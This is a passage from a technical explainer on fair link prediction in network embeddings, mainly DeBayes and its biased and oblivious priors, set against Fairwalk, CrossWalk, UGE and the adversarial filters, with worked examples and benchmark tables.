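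They also tested a version without projection, in which the attribute has its own dimensions and the model can store the information there. On the political blogs, the linear support vector machine predicted affiliation from the remaining dimensions almost as well as from ordinary vectors. Their analysis shows that this happens because both parts of the embedding start from random values and learn at the same time, so ordinary updates leave traces of the attribute in both. DeBayes also models group differences separately, but it determines their effect before it starts learning the vectors.

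## DeBayes: putting group differences in a prior so that the embedding need not learn them

Buyl and De Bie adapted DeBayes from Conditional Network Embedding (CNE). DeBayes builds a probability model of how often each person links to each group, then learns vectors that capture what this model does not explain. To recommend links, it combines the vectors with a different model that ignores the groups.

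### Conditional Network Embedding

Some features of a network are hard to express as distances. A node with thousands of links has to be near thousands of others, so popular nodes crowd together in the centre, leaving less room to show which nodes are similar. *Conditional Network Embeddings* (Kang, Lijffijt and De Bie, 2018) puts such features into a prior, an estimate, made before the program learns any vectors, of how likely each pair of nodes is to be linked.

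A university database of 403 entries, including students, courses and degree programmes, shows how the prior changes the embedding. When the prior contained only the overall density of links, the most connected entries gathered in the middle of the map. When it also contained each entry's number of links, courses appeared near the programmes they belonged to.

To build the prior, the analyst chooses some statistics of the network, such as each node's number of links, called its degree. Many probability models would reproduce these statistics on average. CNE uses the one with maximum entropy, which is as uncertain as possible about everything else and so adds no further assumptions. In this model every pair has its own independent link probability $\pi_{uv}$. If the statistics are the degrees, these probabilities have the form

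$$\ln\frac{\pi_{uv}}{1-\pi_{uv}}=\lambda_u+\lambda_v.$$

The program adjusts one number $\lambda$ per node until every node's expected number of links equals its actual number. In the example network, everyone has 10 friends among 199 other people, so the prior probability of a link is 10/199 ≈ 0.050 for every pair.

The vectors then raise or lower this probability. CNE assumes that distances between linked nodes follow a half-normal distribution, the right-hand half of a bell curve centred on zero, with spread $\sigma_1$. Distances between unlinked nodes follow a wider one, with spread $\sigma_2$. Write $h(d;\sigma)$ for the density of this distribution at distance $d$, which is proportional to $\frac1\sigma e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a link between two nodes at distance $d$:

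$$P_{uv}=\frac{\pi_{uv}\,h(d;\sigma_1)}{\pi_{uv}\,h(d;\sigma_1)+(1-\pi_{uv})\,h(d;\sigma_2)}.$$

The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, the probability of a link divided by the probability of no link. *Conditional Network Embedding, a Latent Space Distance perspective* (2020) rewrites it as

$$\ln\frac{P_{uv}}{1-P_{uv}}=\ln\frac{\pi_{uv}}{1-\pi_{uv}}+\ln\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}-\frac12\left(\frac1{\sigma_1^2}-\frac1{\sigma_2^2}\right)d^2.$$

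The prior and the distance contribute separate terms, which is what later allows DeBayes to replace one and keep the other.

In their link prediction tests, Kang and colleagues set $\sigma_1=1$ and $\sigma_2=2$. A distance of $d$ between two nodes in the embedding then multiplies the prior odds of a link by $2e^{-0.375d^2}$. For two people in the example network at distance 1, the factor is 1.37, and the link probability rises from 0.050 to 0.068. At distance 3, the factor is 0.068, and the probability falls from 0.050 to 0.004. A distance of 1.36 leaves the prior unchanged.

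Even at distance zero, the odds can only double, so no pair in the example network could have a probability above 0.096. A larger $\sigma_2$ gives the vectors more influence, and Buyl and De Bie later used a default of 16. With that value and $\sigma_1$ still at 1, the probability is 0.34 at distance 1, 0.009 at distance 3, and at most 0.46.

Training adjusts the vectors to make the observed network as probable as possible. Each node $v$ linked to $u$ pulls the vector of $u$ towards its own with a force proportional to $d(1-P_{uv})$, and each unlinked node pushes it away with a force proportional to $d\,P_{uv}$. A link therefore has a strong effect on the vectors if the model gives it a low probability, and little effect if that probability is already high.

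### Training with a biased prior

DeBayes extends the prior from each person's total number of friends to the number in each group. For every node $u$ and every group $V_s$, the expected number of links must equal the actual number:

$$\sum_{v\in V_s}\pi_{uv}=\text{number of } u\text{'s neighbours in } V_s.$$

Buyl and De Bie call the result a biased prior because it reproduces the network's group differences, and they call the ordinary degree prior oblivious. In the example network, the link probability under the biased prior is 8/99 = 0.081 for two people in the same group and 2/100 = 0.020 for two people in different groups.

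The table shows how this changes the forces on one person's vector if every pair is at the distance that leaves the prior unchanged. This is a simplification, because two hundred vectors cannot all be equally far apart in a few dimensions, but the calculation shows which way training starts to move them.

| Force on one person's vector | Oblivious prior | Biased prior |
|---|---|---|
| Pull from each of 8 same-group friends | 0.950 | 0.919 |
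| Pull from each of 2 cross-group friends | 0.950 | 0.980 |
| Push from each of 91 same-group non-friends | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Push from each of 98 cross-group non-friends | 0.050 | 0.020 |
| Net pull from own group | 3.03 | 0 |
| Net pull from other group | −3.03 | 0 |

With the oblivious prior, each person moves towards their own group and away from the other, so the groups separate. With the biased prior, the forces from each group cancel. A cross-group friendship now pulls more strongly than a same-group one because the prior made it less likely. The difference is only 7 per cent here, but it grows as the vectors get closer: at distance 1, with $\sigma_2=16$, the pull is 0.83 for a cross-group friendship and 0.54 for a same-group one.

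Non-friends matter at least as much, since there are many more of them. Under the biased prior, a non-friend in the same group repels a node four times as strongly as one in the other group. If the two groups began to separate, cross-group probabilities would fall below 0.020, the repulsion between the groups would weaken, and the friendships would pull them back together. The biased prior therefore removes the benefit of simply separating the groups and also counteracts such a separation.

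The political blog network is a real example of this. CNE with the oblivious prior produced the ordinary embedding that separated liberal and conservative blogs. The biased prior already accounts for the shortage of links between the two sides, so the embedding no longer has to separate them. Buyl and De Bie explain that a blog that usually links to liberal blogs then does not have to be near every liberal blog, while its few links to conservative blogs strongly affect its position.

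### Why prediction needs a different prior

Training with the biased prior keeps group differences out of the vectors, but using the same prior for prediction puts them back into the recommendations. In the example network, with $\sigma_2=16$, two people at distance 1 would then score 0.46 if they belong to the same group and 0.17 if they do not. DeBayes therefore switches to the oblivious prior after training, which gives both pairs a score of 0.34.

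The next table gives the results of the four ways to combine the two priors, for an idealised version of the example network in which vectors can encode only group membership. Vectors trained with the oblivious prior reproduce the groups' actual link rates, while vectors trained with the biased prior contain no information about the groups.

| Training prior | Prediction prior | Same-group score | Cross-group score | Ratio |
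|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | Oblivious (CNE) | 0.081 | 0.020 | 4 |
| Biased | Biased | 0.081 | 0.020 | 4 |
| Biased | Oblivious (DeBayes) | 0.050 | 0.050 | 1 |
| Oblivious | Biased | 0.127 | 0.008 | 16 |

CNE with its usual prior discriminates through the vectors. Using the biased prior for both training and prediction gives the same scores, but the discrimination comes through the prior. Training with the oblivious prior and predicting with the biased one counts the group difference twice, which Buyl and De Bie note is rarely desirable because it enforces unfairness and probably makes predictions less accurate. DeBayes trains with the biased prior and predicts with the oblivious one, which is the only combination that leaves the group difference out of the predictions.

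A service can thus turn fairness on or off without retraining. For example, it could use the same vectors with the biased prior to study how the network is likely to grow, and with the oblivious prior to recommend friends.

DeBayes resembles the latent space models that statisticians have used for social networks since 2002. These also explain links through positions in a space, and many include other known influences as separate terms. *Local Information for Global Network Estimation in Latent Space Models* (2025) gives the example of a term for whether two people share a political party, whose coefficient is positive if people in the same party are more likely to link. DeBayes in effect fits such a term and removes it for prediction, but it has a separate number for every person and group rather than one coefficient for the whole network.

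### What individual counts add

This detail helps with the isolated neighbourhoods that neither Fairwalk nor UGE's edge weights could handle. In the variant of the example network where only half of each group has friends in the other group, the biased prior assigns a probability of 0 to any cross-group link involving someone without such friends. If two people from different groups both have such friends, it assigns a probability of 4/50 = 0.08 to a link between them.

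With a prior of zero, people in the other group do not push an isolated person away, so this person's lack of outside friends no longer separates the vectors. Everyone in the variant has 10 friends, so the oblivious prior is again 0.050 for every pair, and a recommender can suggest cross-group friends to isolated people too. However, people in the other group do not pull an isolated person closer either. The distance between them depends only on indirect connections, mostly through friends who know outsiders, so the vectors contain less evidence about which outsiders would suit the isolated person.

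DeBayes also works when only some nodes have the attribute. On MovieLens, the biased prior matches how many women and how many men rated each film, and how many films each viewer rated. If far more women than men rated a film, the prior gives women a higher probability of having rated it, so their vectors do not have to be near the film's vector to reflect that difference.

### Patterns that the prior does not contain

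The vectors can still encode any group difference that the prior's statistics miss. In the earlier example with hobbies, the network has 20 circles of ten people, each entirely within one group, and all 8 of a person's same-group friends are in their own circle. The biased prior accounts for the 8 same-group friends and 2 cross-group friends, but not for the circles. It spreads the 8 friendships evenly over the group, so it predicts only 0.7 friends among the nine others in a person's circle. Training must place the members of each circle close together to account for the remaining friendships.

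Since all members of a circle belong to the same group, a probe that learns where the circles are can predict any member's group. A classifier with curved boundaries is well suited to this. This may explain a result on the co-author network, where research teams form such circles and many have members from only one continent. DeBayes made it harder for logistic regression to predict a scientist's continent, but a support vector machine with curved boundaries could still separate the continents well.

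The scores can also be unfair, because switching the prior does not change the distances. It gives equal scores to pairs with equal distances and degrees. With $\sigma_2=16$, two friends in the same circle could score up to 0.46, while cross-group friends at the neutral distance would score 0.050. Equal opportunity would then fail by about 0.41. Demographic parity is not guaranteed either, because same-group and cross-group pairs have different mixtures of distances.

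Groups can also differ in ways that counts of direct neighbours don't capture. *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily* (Marey, Perez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including how close a group's members are to everyone else, how many shortest paths between other people run through them, and how densely their neighbours are linked to each other. The biased prior matches each person's degree and mix of neighbours, but these wider patterns can still affect the vectors.

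Results on the political blogs suggest that some information about the groups remains in the embedding. The AUC of a logistic regression probe fell from 0.97 with CNE to 0.64 with DeBayes in *All of the Fairness for Edge Prediction with Optimal Transport*, and from 0.98 to 0.70 in *The KL-Divergence between a Graph Model and its Fair I-Projection*, a later paper by Buyl and De Bie. These are large reductions, but guessing would give 0.5. Marey and colleagues measured a larger parity gap on the blogs with DeBayes (0.42) than with node2vec (0.35), a discrepancy that the next section examines.

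Like UGE's weights, the biased prior cannot separate the effects of bias from those of harmless causes such as living close together. It absorbs both kinds of effect, and the oblivious prior does not restore either.

### When the oblivious prior is not neutral

The oblivious prior ignores group labels, but it still contains degrees, which can differ between groups. Suppose that in a network of 200 people, members of one group have 12 friends each and members of the other have 8. The degree prior is then 0.072 for two people in the first group, 0.048 for a mixed pair and 0.032 for two people in the second. Demographic parity fails by 0.040 even if the vectors contain no information about the groups.

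Whether this is unfair depends on why the degrees differ. If users in one group are more active, a service may consider higher scores for them acceptable. If members of the other group have fewer friends because people exclude them, the oblivious prior carries that exclusion into the recommendations.

For such cases, Buyl and De Bie suggest a density prior, which matches only the total number of links and gives every pair the same probability, 0.050 in this example. This removes the prior's parity gap, but also all its information about which individuals are popular, including differences within each group.

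This loss could be large, because a degree prior without any vectors predicts links with an AUC of 0.927 on the political blogs, 0.902 on MovieLens and 0.845 on Facebook. Kang and colleagues compared CNE with density and degree priors. The density prior was almost as good on Facebook, where both had an AUC of 0.991, but on a network of words that occur together in Wikipedia it reached only 0.842, against 0.916 for the degree prior.

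DeBayes would probably lose more than this comparison suggests. CNE trained with a density prior can store some information about node degrees in its vectors by placing high-degree nodes near the centre. DeBayes trains with a prior that already contains the degrees, so its vectors are unlikely to store much about them, and a density prior at prediction time does not supply them either.

For the political blogs, removing degrees from the prediction prior would have gained very little. The largest gap between average scores was 0.004 with the degree prior alone and 0.077 for CNE with its vectors, so nearly all of CNE's gap came from the vectors. An analyst can make the same check on another network before training any vectors, by comparing the oblivious prior's average for each combination of groups.

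### Ages, occupations and too many constraints

The biased prior requires a separate count for every attribute value. Gender and continent have few values, but exact age would need a constraint for each year of age and each film, which Buyl and De Bie considered intractable. They therefore divided ages into seven brackets, with boundaries at 18, 25, 35, 45, 50 and 56 in their later experiments. This puts a viewer of 34 in the same group as one of 25 but not one of 35. If tastes change gradually with age, the prior captures differences between brackets but not within them. Buyl and De Bie leave better constraints for continuous attributes to future work.

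When DeBayes handles several attributes at once, its prior matches the counts for each attribute separately. On MovieLens, this takes 30 constraints for each film (2 for gender, 7 for age and 21 for occupation) instead of the 294 needed to cover every combination. But the vectors then have to learn any pattern that the separate counts miss, so DeBayes, like the adversarial filters, can leave groups defined by a combination of attributes unprotected.

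Adding constraints for the combinations would create a different problem. If the constraints determine the network completely, the prior predicts every link and nothing is left for the vectors to encode. Buyl and De Bie warn against this. In a sparse network, it can happen to individual nodes long before it happens to the whole network.

If a film's only rating comes from a female librarian aged 28, the constraints require one rating from women, one from the 25–34 age bracket and one from librarians, with none from any other gender, age bracket or occupation. So only female librarians aged 25 to 34 could have rated the film. If the data contain just one such viewer, the prior gives her a probability of 1 and everyone else a probability of 0. No pair then moves the film's vector, which stays at its random starting position. When the oblivious prior later replaces the biased one, the film's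 recommendations depend partly on that position.

Small counts are also an unreliable guide to a person's preferences. If a scientist has three co-authors, all in Europe, the biased prior gives zero probability to a link with anyone on another continent, although three co-authors are weak evidence of whom the scientist would work with in future. The oblivious prior removes the zero at prediction time, but the embedding learned nothing from the scientist's missing links to other continents during training.

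### Using the vectors without the priors

DeBayes relies on both the vectors and the switch to an oblivious prior to debias link predictions. A service that takes only the vectors and scores pairs another way loses the information in that prior.

Kang and colleagues found a similar loss of information when they used CNE to predict bloggers' interests. They measured macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare and common interests equal weight. A logistic regression scored 0.18 on CNE's vectors and 0.25 on DeepWalk's. They attribute CNE's lower score to potentially useful information that was in the prior and therefore missing from the vectors. When they instead added each interest to the network as a node and used CNE's own formula to predict links to it, the score was 0.29. DeBayes moves still more information into the prior, so its vectors are likely to be less useful on their own.

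A service that scores DeBayes vectors with dot products would also get results that depend partly on an arbitrary choice of origin. CNE's formula depends only on the distances between vectors, so moving them all by the same amount doesn't affect its output, but it does change their dot products. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a dot product of 0. If both move by (10, 10), their distance stays the same but their dot product becomes 220.

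A classifier trained on pairs of vectors avoids this problem but can bring back bias. It learns from the network's links, 80 per cent of which are within groups in the example. If the vectors still contain information about group membership, the classifier can use it to improve its predictions. CNE's formula has no such training step, so this information affects its predictions only through the distances between vectors.

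### No fairness weight to tune

Unlike UGE-R and the adversarial filters, DeBayes has no parameter for the strength of a fairness penalty. The analyst chooses which statistics the biased prior should match, and training then only fits the embedding to the network. This avoids the need to tune a penalty weight and any conflict between two training objectives.

DeBayes also takes less computing time than adding a fairness penalty. In later tests by Buyl and De Bie on the political blogs data, DeBayes took 98 seconds and CNE took 105, while CNE with a direct penalty for violating demographic parity took 574.

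However, DeBayes does not let the analyst set how much accuracy to give up for fairness. It has no weight to adjust if the gap between groups remains too large or accuracy falls too far. One could take a weighted average of the two priors' log-odds at prediction time to get intermediate scores, but Buyl and De Bie did not test this, and it would not change what the vectors encode. DeBayes also does not directly target a particular fairness standard, such as demographic parity or equal opportunity. The penalty in *The KL-Divergence between a Graph Model and its Fair I-Projection* has a version for each of these two standards, with adjustable strength.

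Some of CNE's ordinary settings can also affect fairness. In their code notes, Buyl and De Bie advise trying values of $\sigma_2$ between 2 and 64 to improve the AUC. With $\sigma_1=1$, the vectors can at most double a pair's odds of a link when $\sigma_2=2$, but can multiply them by up to 64 when $\sigma_2=64$. If the vectors still contain group information, a higher $\sigma_2$ can give it more influence on the scores. An analyst who chooses $\sigma_2$ for accuracy alone may unintentionally change the fairness of the recommendations.

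## The methods tested on the same networks

Two comparisons tested several of these methods on the same networks, but their results for DeBayes conflict. In 2020 Buyl and De Bie found that it made predictions fairer with a smaller loss of accuracy than the adversarial filters did. In 2026 Marey and colleagues found larger fairness gaps on political blogs with DeBayes than with uncorrected node2vec. The step that turns vectors into scores may explain much of the difference.

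### DeBayes, the filters and Fairwalk in 2020

Buyl and De Bie used two networks. The first is the co-author network described in the section on Fairwalk, with continent as the sensitive attribute. Its 6,965 links come from papers at eight machine learning and data mining venues. The second, MovieLens-100k, links viewers to films through 100,000 ratings, with the viewers' gender, age bracket and occupation as the sensitive attributes. Buyl and De Bie ignored the number of stars, so a link means only that a viewer rated a film. Bose and Hamilton had instead tested their filters on predicting the ratings themselves.

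Buyl and De Bie compared each method with its uncorrected version: DeBayes with CNE, the filters with a penalty of zero, and Fairwalk with node2vec. This separates the effect of the fairness technique from the quality of the underlying embedding. They ran everything ten times with new random splits and tuned the main settings for link prediction AUC. For the filters, they tried penalty strengths of 0, 5, 25 and 100 and went no higher because the AUC was already much lower than for the other methods.

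On MovieLens, neither the logistic regression nor the support vector machine could predict gender, age or occupation from DeBayes vectors better than chance, and the AUC fell only a little. DeBayes did less well on the co-author network, where the support vector machine could still predict continent. The adversarial filters hid continent even from the support vector machine, but they lowered the AUC a lot.

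DeBayes produced fairer scores than CNE. The adversarial filters improved every fairness measure once the penalty was large enough, but the AUC dropped sharply. Fairwalk kept its AUC on both networks, but its only significant improvement was in demographic parity for gender on MovieLens. Equal opportunity and the variance of recommendation rates got worse.

Parity improved even though recommendation rates became less equal. This is possible because parity compares the groups' average scores, while recommendation rates depend only on the highest scores. Neither measure takes the true links into account. Suppose a program scores two films for each viewer, at 0.9 and 0.1 for every woman and 0.5 and 0.5 for every man. The averages are equal, but a service that recommends everything above 0.8 would recommend films only to women. Users see only the recommendations, so Fairwalk's one success here,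 the improvement in parity, is a weak one.

Neither DeBayes nor the filters came close to the fairness of random scores on MovieLens, although probes could no longer predict gender from the vectors. The choice of test pairs may partly explain this. Half of them are real links, so if one gender rates more films per person, more of its test pairs are links, and any accurate predictor will give that gender higher scores on average. The gaps were also small before any correction, which left little room for improvement.

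The DeBayes team designed this test and tuned the competing methods, so the results call for caution. They left most of the filters' settings at their defaults, and better choices might have reduced the loss of AUC. They suggest that the adversarial penalty is unstable, but a steep loss could have other causes, such as removing useful information along with the attribute. In their favour, they used a second, stronger probe, which showed that their own method failed on the continent attribute. They published the results as charts without printed values, so readers can't tell exactly how large the differences were.

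### Why Fairwalk made gender easier to guess

Films in MovieLens have no gender, so Fairwalk rebalances only the steps from films to viewers. This explains why the vectors still contain information about gender, but not why gender became easier to guess from them.

One possible cause is the rebalancing. If 70 men and 30 women rated a film, an ordinary walk moves from the film to each of them with probability 1 per cent. Under Fairwalk, the probability is 1.67 per cent for each woman and 0.71 per cent for each man. If all films had this mix of viewers, a woman would receive about 2.3 times as many visits as a man who had rated the same number of films. Her vector would be used in more training steps, which could change its length, for example, and a probe could use such a difference to identify women. In an ordinary walk, the number of visits depends on how many films someone rated and not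 directly on gender. Buyl and De Bie did not test this or any other explanation.

### The 2026 benchmark

Marey and colleagues ran their benchmark to study k-hop fairness, a measure that takes distance in the network into account, but they also reported the usual gaps between same-group and cross-group pairs. They used five networks:

- *Political blogs*: 1,222 blogs, with political affiliation as the sensitive attribute.
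- *Facebook*: 1,034 people, with gender.
- *Pokec*: 2,779 people, with region.
- *Citeseer*: 3,264 nodes from the research literature, with field of research.
- *Synthetic*: 950 nodes in three groups.

Each entry in the table gives the demographic parity gap, the equal opportunity gap and the AUC, averaged over ten random splits. GCN and node2vec have no fairness correction. Graphair learns to change a network's links and node features in ways that make a graph neural network fairer.

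| Method | Political blogs | Facebook | Pokec | Citeseer | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| node2vec | 0.35 / 0.26 / 0.76 | 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.93 | 0.16 / 0.05 / 0.79 | 0.17 / 0.08 / 0.74 | 0.32 / 0.31 / 0.74 |
| Fairwalk | 0.14 / 0.03 / 0.67 | 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.92 | 0.13 / 0.02 / 0.77 | 0.17 / 0.07 / 0.80 | 0.22 / 0.19 / 0.66 |
| CrossWalk | 0.13 / 0.11 / 0.68 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.57 | 0.15 / 0.02 / 0.79 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.52 | 0.24 / 0.21 / 0.67 |
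| DeBayes | 0.42 / 0.33 / 0.73 | 0.01 / 0.05 / 0.92 | 0.08 / 0.03 / 0.60 | 0.19 / 0.13 / 0.79 | 0.51 / 0.44 / 0.77 |
| UGE | 0.06 / 0.10 / 0.61 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.54 | 0.02 / 0.01 / 0.55 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.49 | 0.02 / 0.04 / 0.52 |
| GCN | 0.20 / 0.09 / 0.89 | 0.00 / 0.02 / 0.93 | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.76 | 0.05 / 0.04 / 0.63 | 0.30 / 0.27 / 0.75 |
| Graphair | 0.10 / 0.02 / 0.86 | 0.01 / 0.03 / 0.78 | 0.02 / 0.00 / 0.72 | 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.57 | 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.62 |

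On the political blogs, Fairwalk and CrossWalk cut the parity gap by more than half, but their AUC fell by 0.09 and 0.08 respectively. DeBayes did worse than node2vec on all three measures, by margins larger than the variation between splits. Its gaps were also much larger on the synthetic network. On Citeseer, the difference in parity between DeBayes and node2vec is too small to mean much. Pokec is the only network where DeBayes clearly reduced the parity gap, and its AUC there was only 0.60.

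The choice of base model mattered about as much as the choice of debiasing method. On the blog network, an ordinary GCN had smaller gaps and a much higher AUC than node2vec or DeBayes. Graphair did better than Fairwalk and CrossWalk on every measure on that network, but its predictions on Citeseer were not much better than guessing.

Many of the smallest gaps in the table are worthless because the predictions are close to random. UGE's AUC is between 0.49 and 0.61 on all five networks, and random guessing produces no gap between groups. CrossWalk has the same problem on Facebook and Citeseer. Its low AUC on Facebook is suspicious because Fairwalk's was 0.92 there. People in this network have about 52 friends on average, so most of them should be about equally close to the other gender, and CrossWalk with its usual settings should then behave much like Fairwalk. The low AUC is more likely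 due to the settings or the code than to the idea behind the method.

Similarly, part of Fairwalk's advantage on Citeseer, where its AUC was 0.80 against 0.74 for node2vec, may come from differences between the two programs rather than from the fairness correction. Nodes in this network have fewer than three links on average, so Fairwalk probably has nothing to rebalance in many neighbourhoods. Buyl and De Bie avoided this uncertainty by switching the correction on and off within each method.

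The earlier explanation for Fairwalk's large AUC loss on the larger Facebook network was that it reweights friends in almost every neighbourhood. Most neighbourhoods in the smaller Facebook network should be mixed too, but there the AUC fell only from 0.93 to 0.92, so reweighting alone is not enough to explain the larger loss.

### Small gaps from cautious scores

The parity gap depends on how spread out a method's scores are, while the AUC depends only on their order. Moving each of node2vec's scores on the political blogs 60 per cent of the way towards 0.5 would cut the parity gap from 0.35 to 0.14 and the equal opportunity gap from 0.26 to 0.10. The ranking would stay the same, so the AUC would still be 0.76 and a service that recommends the top-ranked pairs would make the same recommendations.

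These are almost exactly CrossWalk's gaps on the blogs, 0.13 and 0.11, and CrossWalk had a lower AUC. Its figures are therefore not evidence that it recommended more cross-group links than node2vec. Fairwalk's equal opportunity gap of 0.03 is harder to dismiss, because shrinking the scores would have produced a gap of about 0.10.

The same effect complicates the comparison of DeBayes with other methods. CNE's formula starts from the real density of links, whereas a logistic regression trained on equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs gives scores that average about 0.5. In the example network, a predictor that uses only people's groups would score same-group pairs 0.081 and cross-group pairs 0.020 on CNE's scale, a gap of 0.06. On the balanced sample's scale, it would score them 0.62 and 0.28, a gap of 0.35.

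This may partly explain why CNE had smaller parity and equal opportunity gaps than Fairwalk and the filters on the co-author network in 2020, even before Buyl and De Bie applied the biased prior. Only about one pair in 1,100 has a link in that network, so some of CNE's advantage could come from low scores rather than fair ones. Low scores alone would not reduce the variance of recommendation rates, which depends only on the ranking.

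### Why DeBayes did worse than no treatment

Marey and colleagues may have used DeBayes's vectors without the oblivious prior that the method needs for fair predictions. They list Fairwalk, CrossWalk and DeBayes as baselines, then add UGE, Graphair and two others, and write that "for these baselines" they trained a logistic regression on the Hadamard products of the node vectors. The phrase could refer to all seven methods, including DeBayes, or only to the last four.

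The AUC on the political blogs suggests that the benchmark scored DeBayes without the degree prior it normally uses. That prior alone reaches about 0.93 on this network, but DeBayes reached only 0.73 in the benchmark. Even if DeBayes's vectors added no information, they would not normally lower the AUC by 0.20. The low AUC also makes it unlikely that the researchers used CNE's formula but forgot to replace the biased prior, since that prior contains the degrees too.

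A logistic regression on Hadamard products suits DeBayes badly. CNE's formula uses the squared distance between two vectors, which for $x$ and $y$ is

$$\|x-y\|^2=\sum_i x_i^2+\sum_i y_i^2-2\sum_i x_iy_i.$$

The Hadamard product contains only the terms $x_iy_i$. Unless all vectors have the same length, the classifier cannot reconstruct the distances from it.

The previous section noted that a trained classifier can bring back bias, and a faint trace of group membership is enough. Suppose one number in each vector of the example network is +0.1 for one group and −0.1 for the other. In CNE's formula, with $\sigma_1=1$ and $\sigma_2=16$, this difference lowers the log-odds of a cross-group link by only 0.02 and its probability by at most 0.005. In the Hadamard product, the same number becomes +0.01 for same-group pairs and −0.01 for cross-group pairs.

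A logistic regression can multiply this number by any weight that improves its predictions. With a weight of about 73, it would reproduce the link rates in the balanced training sample, 62 per cent for same-group pairs and 28 per cent for cross-group pairs. If it used only this number, the parity and equal opportunity gaps would both be 0.35. A penalty on large weights, which many programs apply by default, would reduce the effect, but the trace would still help predict links. Because the vectors contain little other information, the classifier might rely on group membership more than it would with node2vec's vectors.

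Marey and colleagues generated the synthetic network with a stochastic block model, in which the chance of a link depends only on which blocks the two nodes belong to. If the blocks are the sensitive groups, as the network's strong measured bias suggests, a predictor without group information could do little better than guess. DeBayes had the highest AUC of all methods on this network, 0.77, and the largest parity gap, 0.51. Information about the groups must therefore have entered its scores, but the benchmark does not show whether it came through the vectors or through a prior.

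*Structural Bias Beyond Homophily*, by Marey and colleagues, describes DeBayes as changing its prior for evaluation and reports that it did well on synthetic networks resembling the political blogs. This fits the hypothesis about the scoring step, but the networks and measures were different, and poorly chosen training settings could also have contributed. Scoring the same DeBayes vectors with both the oblivious prior and a logistic regression would test the hypothesis directly, but neither Buyl and De Bie nor Marey and colleagues report doing so.

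### How much the scoring step can change

The problem extends beyond DeBayes. *FairProp* (Kariotakis and Konar, 2026) points out that the adversarial filters and DeBayes both aim to make vectors fair without specifying how this fairness carries over to predictions. It also shows mathematically that the scoring step can increase or reduce bias. Earlier bounds, including the one by Li and colleagues, covered only the dot product of two vectors, but most programs then apply a sigmoid to turn it into a probability.

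For two groups of equal size, with dot products and a sigmoid, the bound by Kariotakis and Konar simplifies to

$$\Delta\mathrm{DP}\le\frac{Q}{2}\left(\delta+\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}C_0}+\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}C_1}\right).$$

Here $Q$ and $\delta$ mean the same as in the bound by Li and colleagues, and $\operatorname{tr}C_0$ and $\operatorname{tr}C_1$ measure how widely the vectors spread within each group. The bound does not fall to zero when the averages coincide.

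For example, suppose every member of group A has the one-dimensional vector 1, while half of group B have 0 and half have 2. Both groups have an average vector of 1, and the dot products satisfy parity because they average 1 for every combination of groups. After the sigmoid, however, the average score is 0.73 for pairs within A, 0.69 for mixed pairs and 0.62 for pairs within B, a difference of up to 0.11. Comparing only same-group with cross-group pairs would hide most of this difference, because the gap between those two averages is 0.015.

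Making the groups' average vectors equal can still greatly reduce the parity gap in practice. Kariotakis and Konar built a graph neural network that does this after every step in which nodes exchange information. On three citation networks, the parity gap fell from between 0.014 and 0.081 to 0.003 or less, and the AUC fell by at most 0.015. Their scoring step, an inner product followed by a sigmoid, suited the fairness correction.

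Their results also show how much a method's performance can differ between studies. EDITS, which changes a network's links and node features before training, had an AUC of 0.879 on Citeseer in their test, with a parity gap of 0.008. In the benchmark by Marey and colleagues, it had an AUC of 0.49 on a network of the same name, no better than guessing, with a gap of 0.00. Kariotakis and Konar trained the vectors together with the inner-product score, whereas Marey and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to finished vectors. The two tests may also have used different versions of the network and different node features, so the scoring step may not explain the whole difference.

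### The missing adversarial filters

Marey and colleagues did not include Bose and Hamilton's filters in their benchmark, so it cannot show whether the steep loss of AUC reported in 2020 still holds. Other recent studies leave much the same gap. The adversarial method in *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily* is FLIP, not the filters. Kariotakis and Konar discuss the filters, but their main link prediction results include neither them nor DeBayes. Surma and colleagues did test the filters in 2025, but on predicting people's salaries and occupations.

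The evidence against using the filters for link prediction therefore still comes mainly from researchers who were proposing a competing method. Buyl and De Bie found a steep loss of AUC on MovieLens, and in the UGE experiments on Pokec, a simple probe could still predict region. In both cases the filters had to hide several attributes of the same people at once, which is harder than hiding one. But the loss of AUC was also significant on the co-author network, which had only one sensitive attribute.

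## How the shape of the network changes which method works

Real networks differ in size, density, homophily and many other ways at once, so a benchmark of five networks cannot show which property made a method succeed or fail. Marey, Perez and colleagues (2026) generated networks in which they could set homophily and relative group sizes separately (*TopoFair*, later retitled *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily*). They found that homophily explains most of the unfairness of ordinary methods, and that other differences between groups still matter when homophily is held constant.

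### Generating the networks

The generator extends a well-known model by Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert, in which a network grows one node at a time and newcomers prefer nodes that already have many links. This produces hubs, a few nodes with far more links than the rest. One setting fixes the share of nodes in each group, and another, $\beta$, controls homophily. A newcomer chooses an existing node $v$ with a chance proportional to

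$$\deg(v)+(e^{\beta}-1)\ \text{ if } v \text{ is in the same group},\qquad \deg(v)\ \text{ otherwise},$$

where $\deg(v)$ is the number of links $v$ already has. With $\beta=2$ the bonus is 6.4. A node with 5 links is then more than twice as attractive to newcomers from its own group as to others, but a hub with 100 links is only 6 per cent more attractive. Homophily therefore affects links to hubs least.

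To create communities, the newcomer first links to one node chosen this way, then draws its other links from the nodes around it. Marey and colleagues fitted three versions of the generator to real networks:

| | Political blogs | Facebook friendships | Co-authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive attribute | Political affiliation | Gender | Gender |
| Nodes | 1,222 | 1,034 | 860 |
| Assortativity, real / generated | 0.81 / 0.82 | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.10 / 0.08 |
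| Links per node, real / generated | 27.4 / 28.6 | 52 / 33 | 6.1 / 6.5 |

The match is good except for the friendship network, where generated nodes have over a third fewer links than real ones. The researchers then varied group size and homophily to produce 1,024 networks of each kind for ordinary methods, and 256 of each kind for fairness methods, which take longer to train. Most of these networks are hypothetical; for example, assortativity reaches 0.5 in the friendship version, compared with 0.06 in the real network.

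The generator also assigns groups without regard to when a node joins. Early nodes tend to become hubs, so the study leaves out a realistic source of inequality, in which one group arrives first and keeps its advantage.

### How much homophily explains

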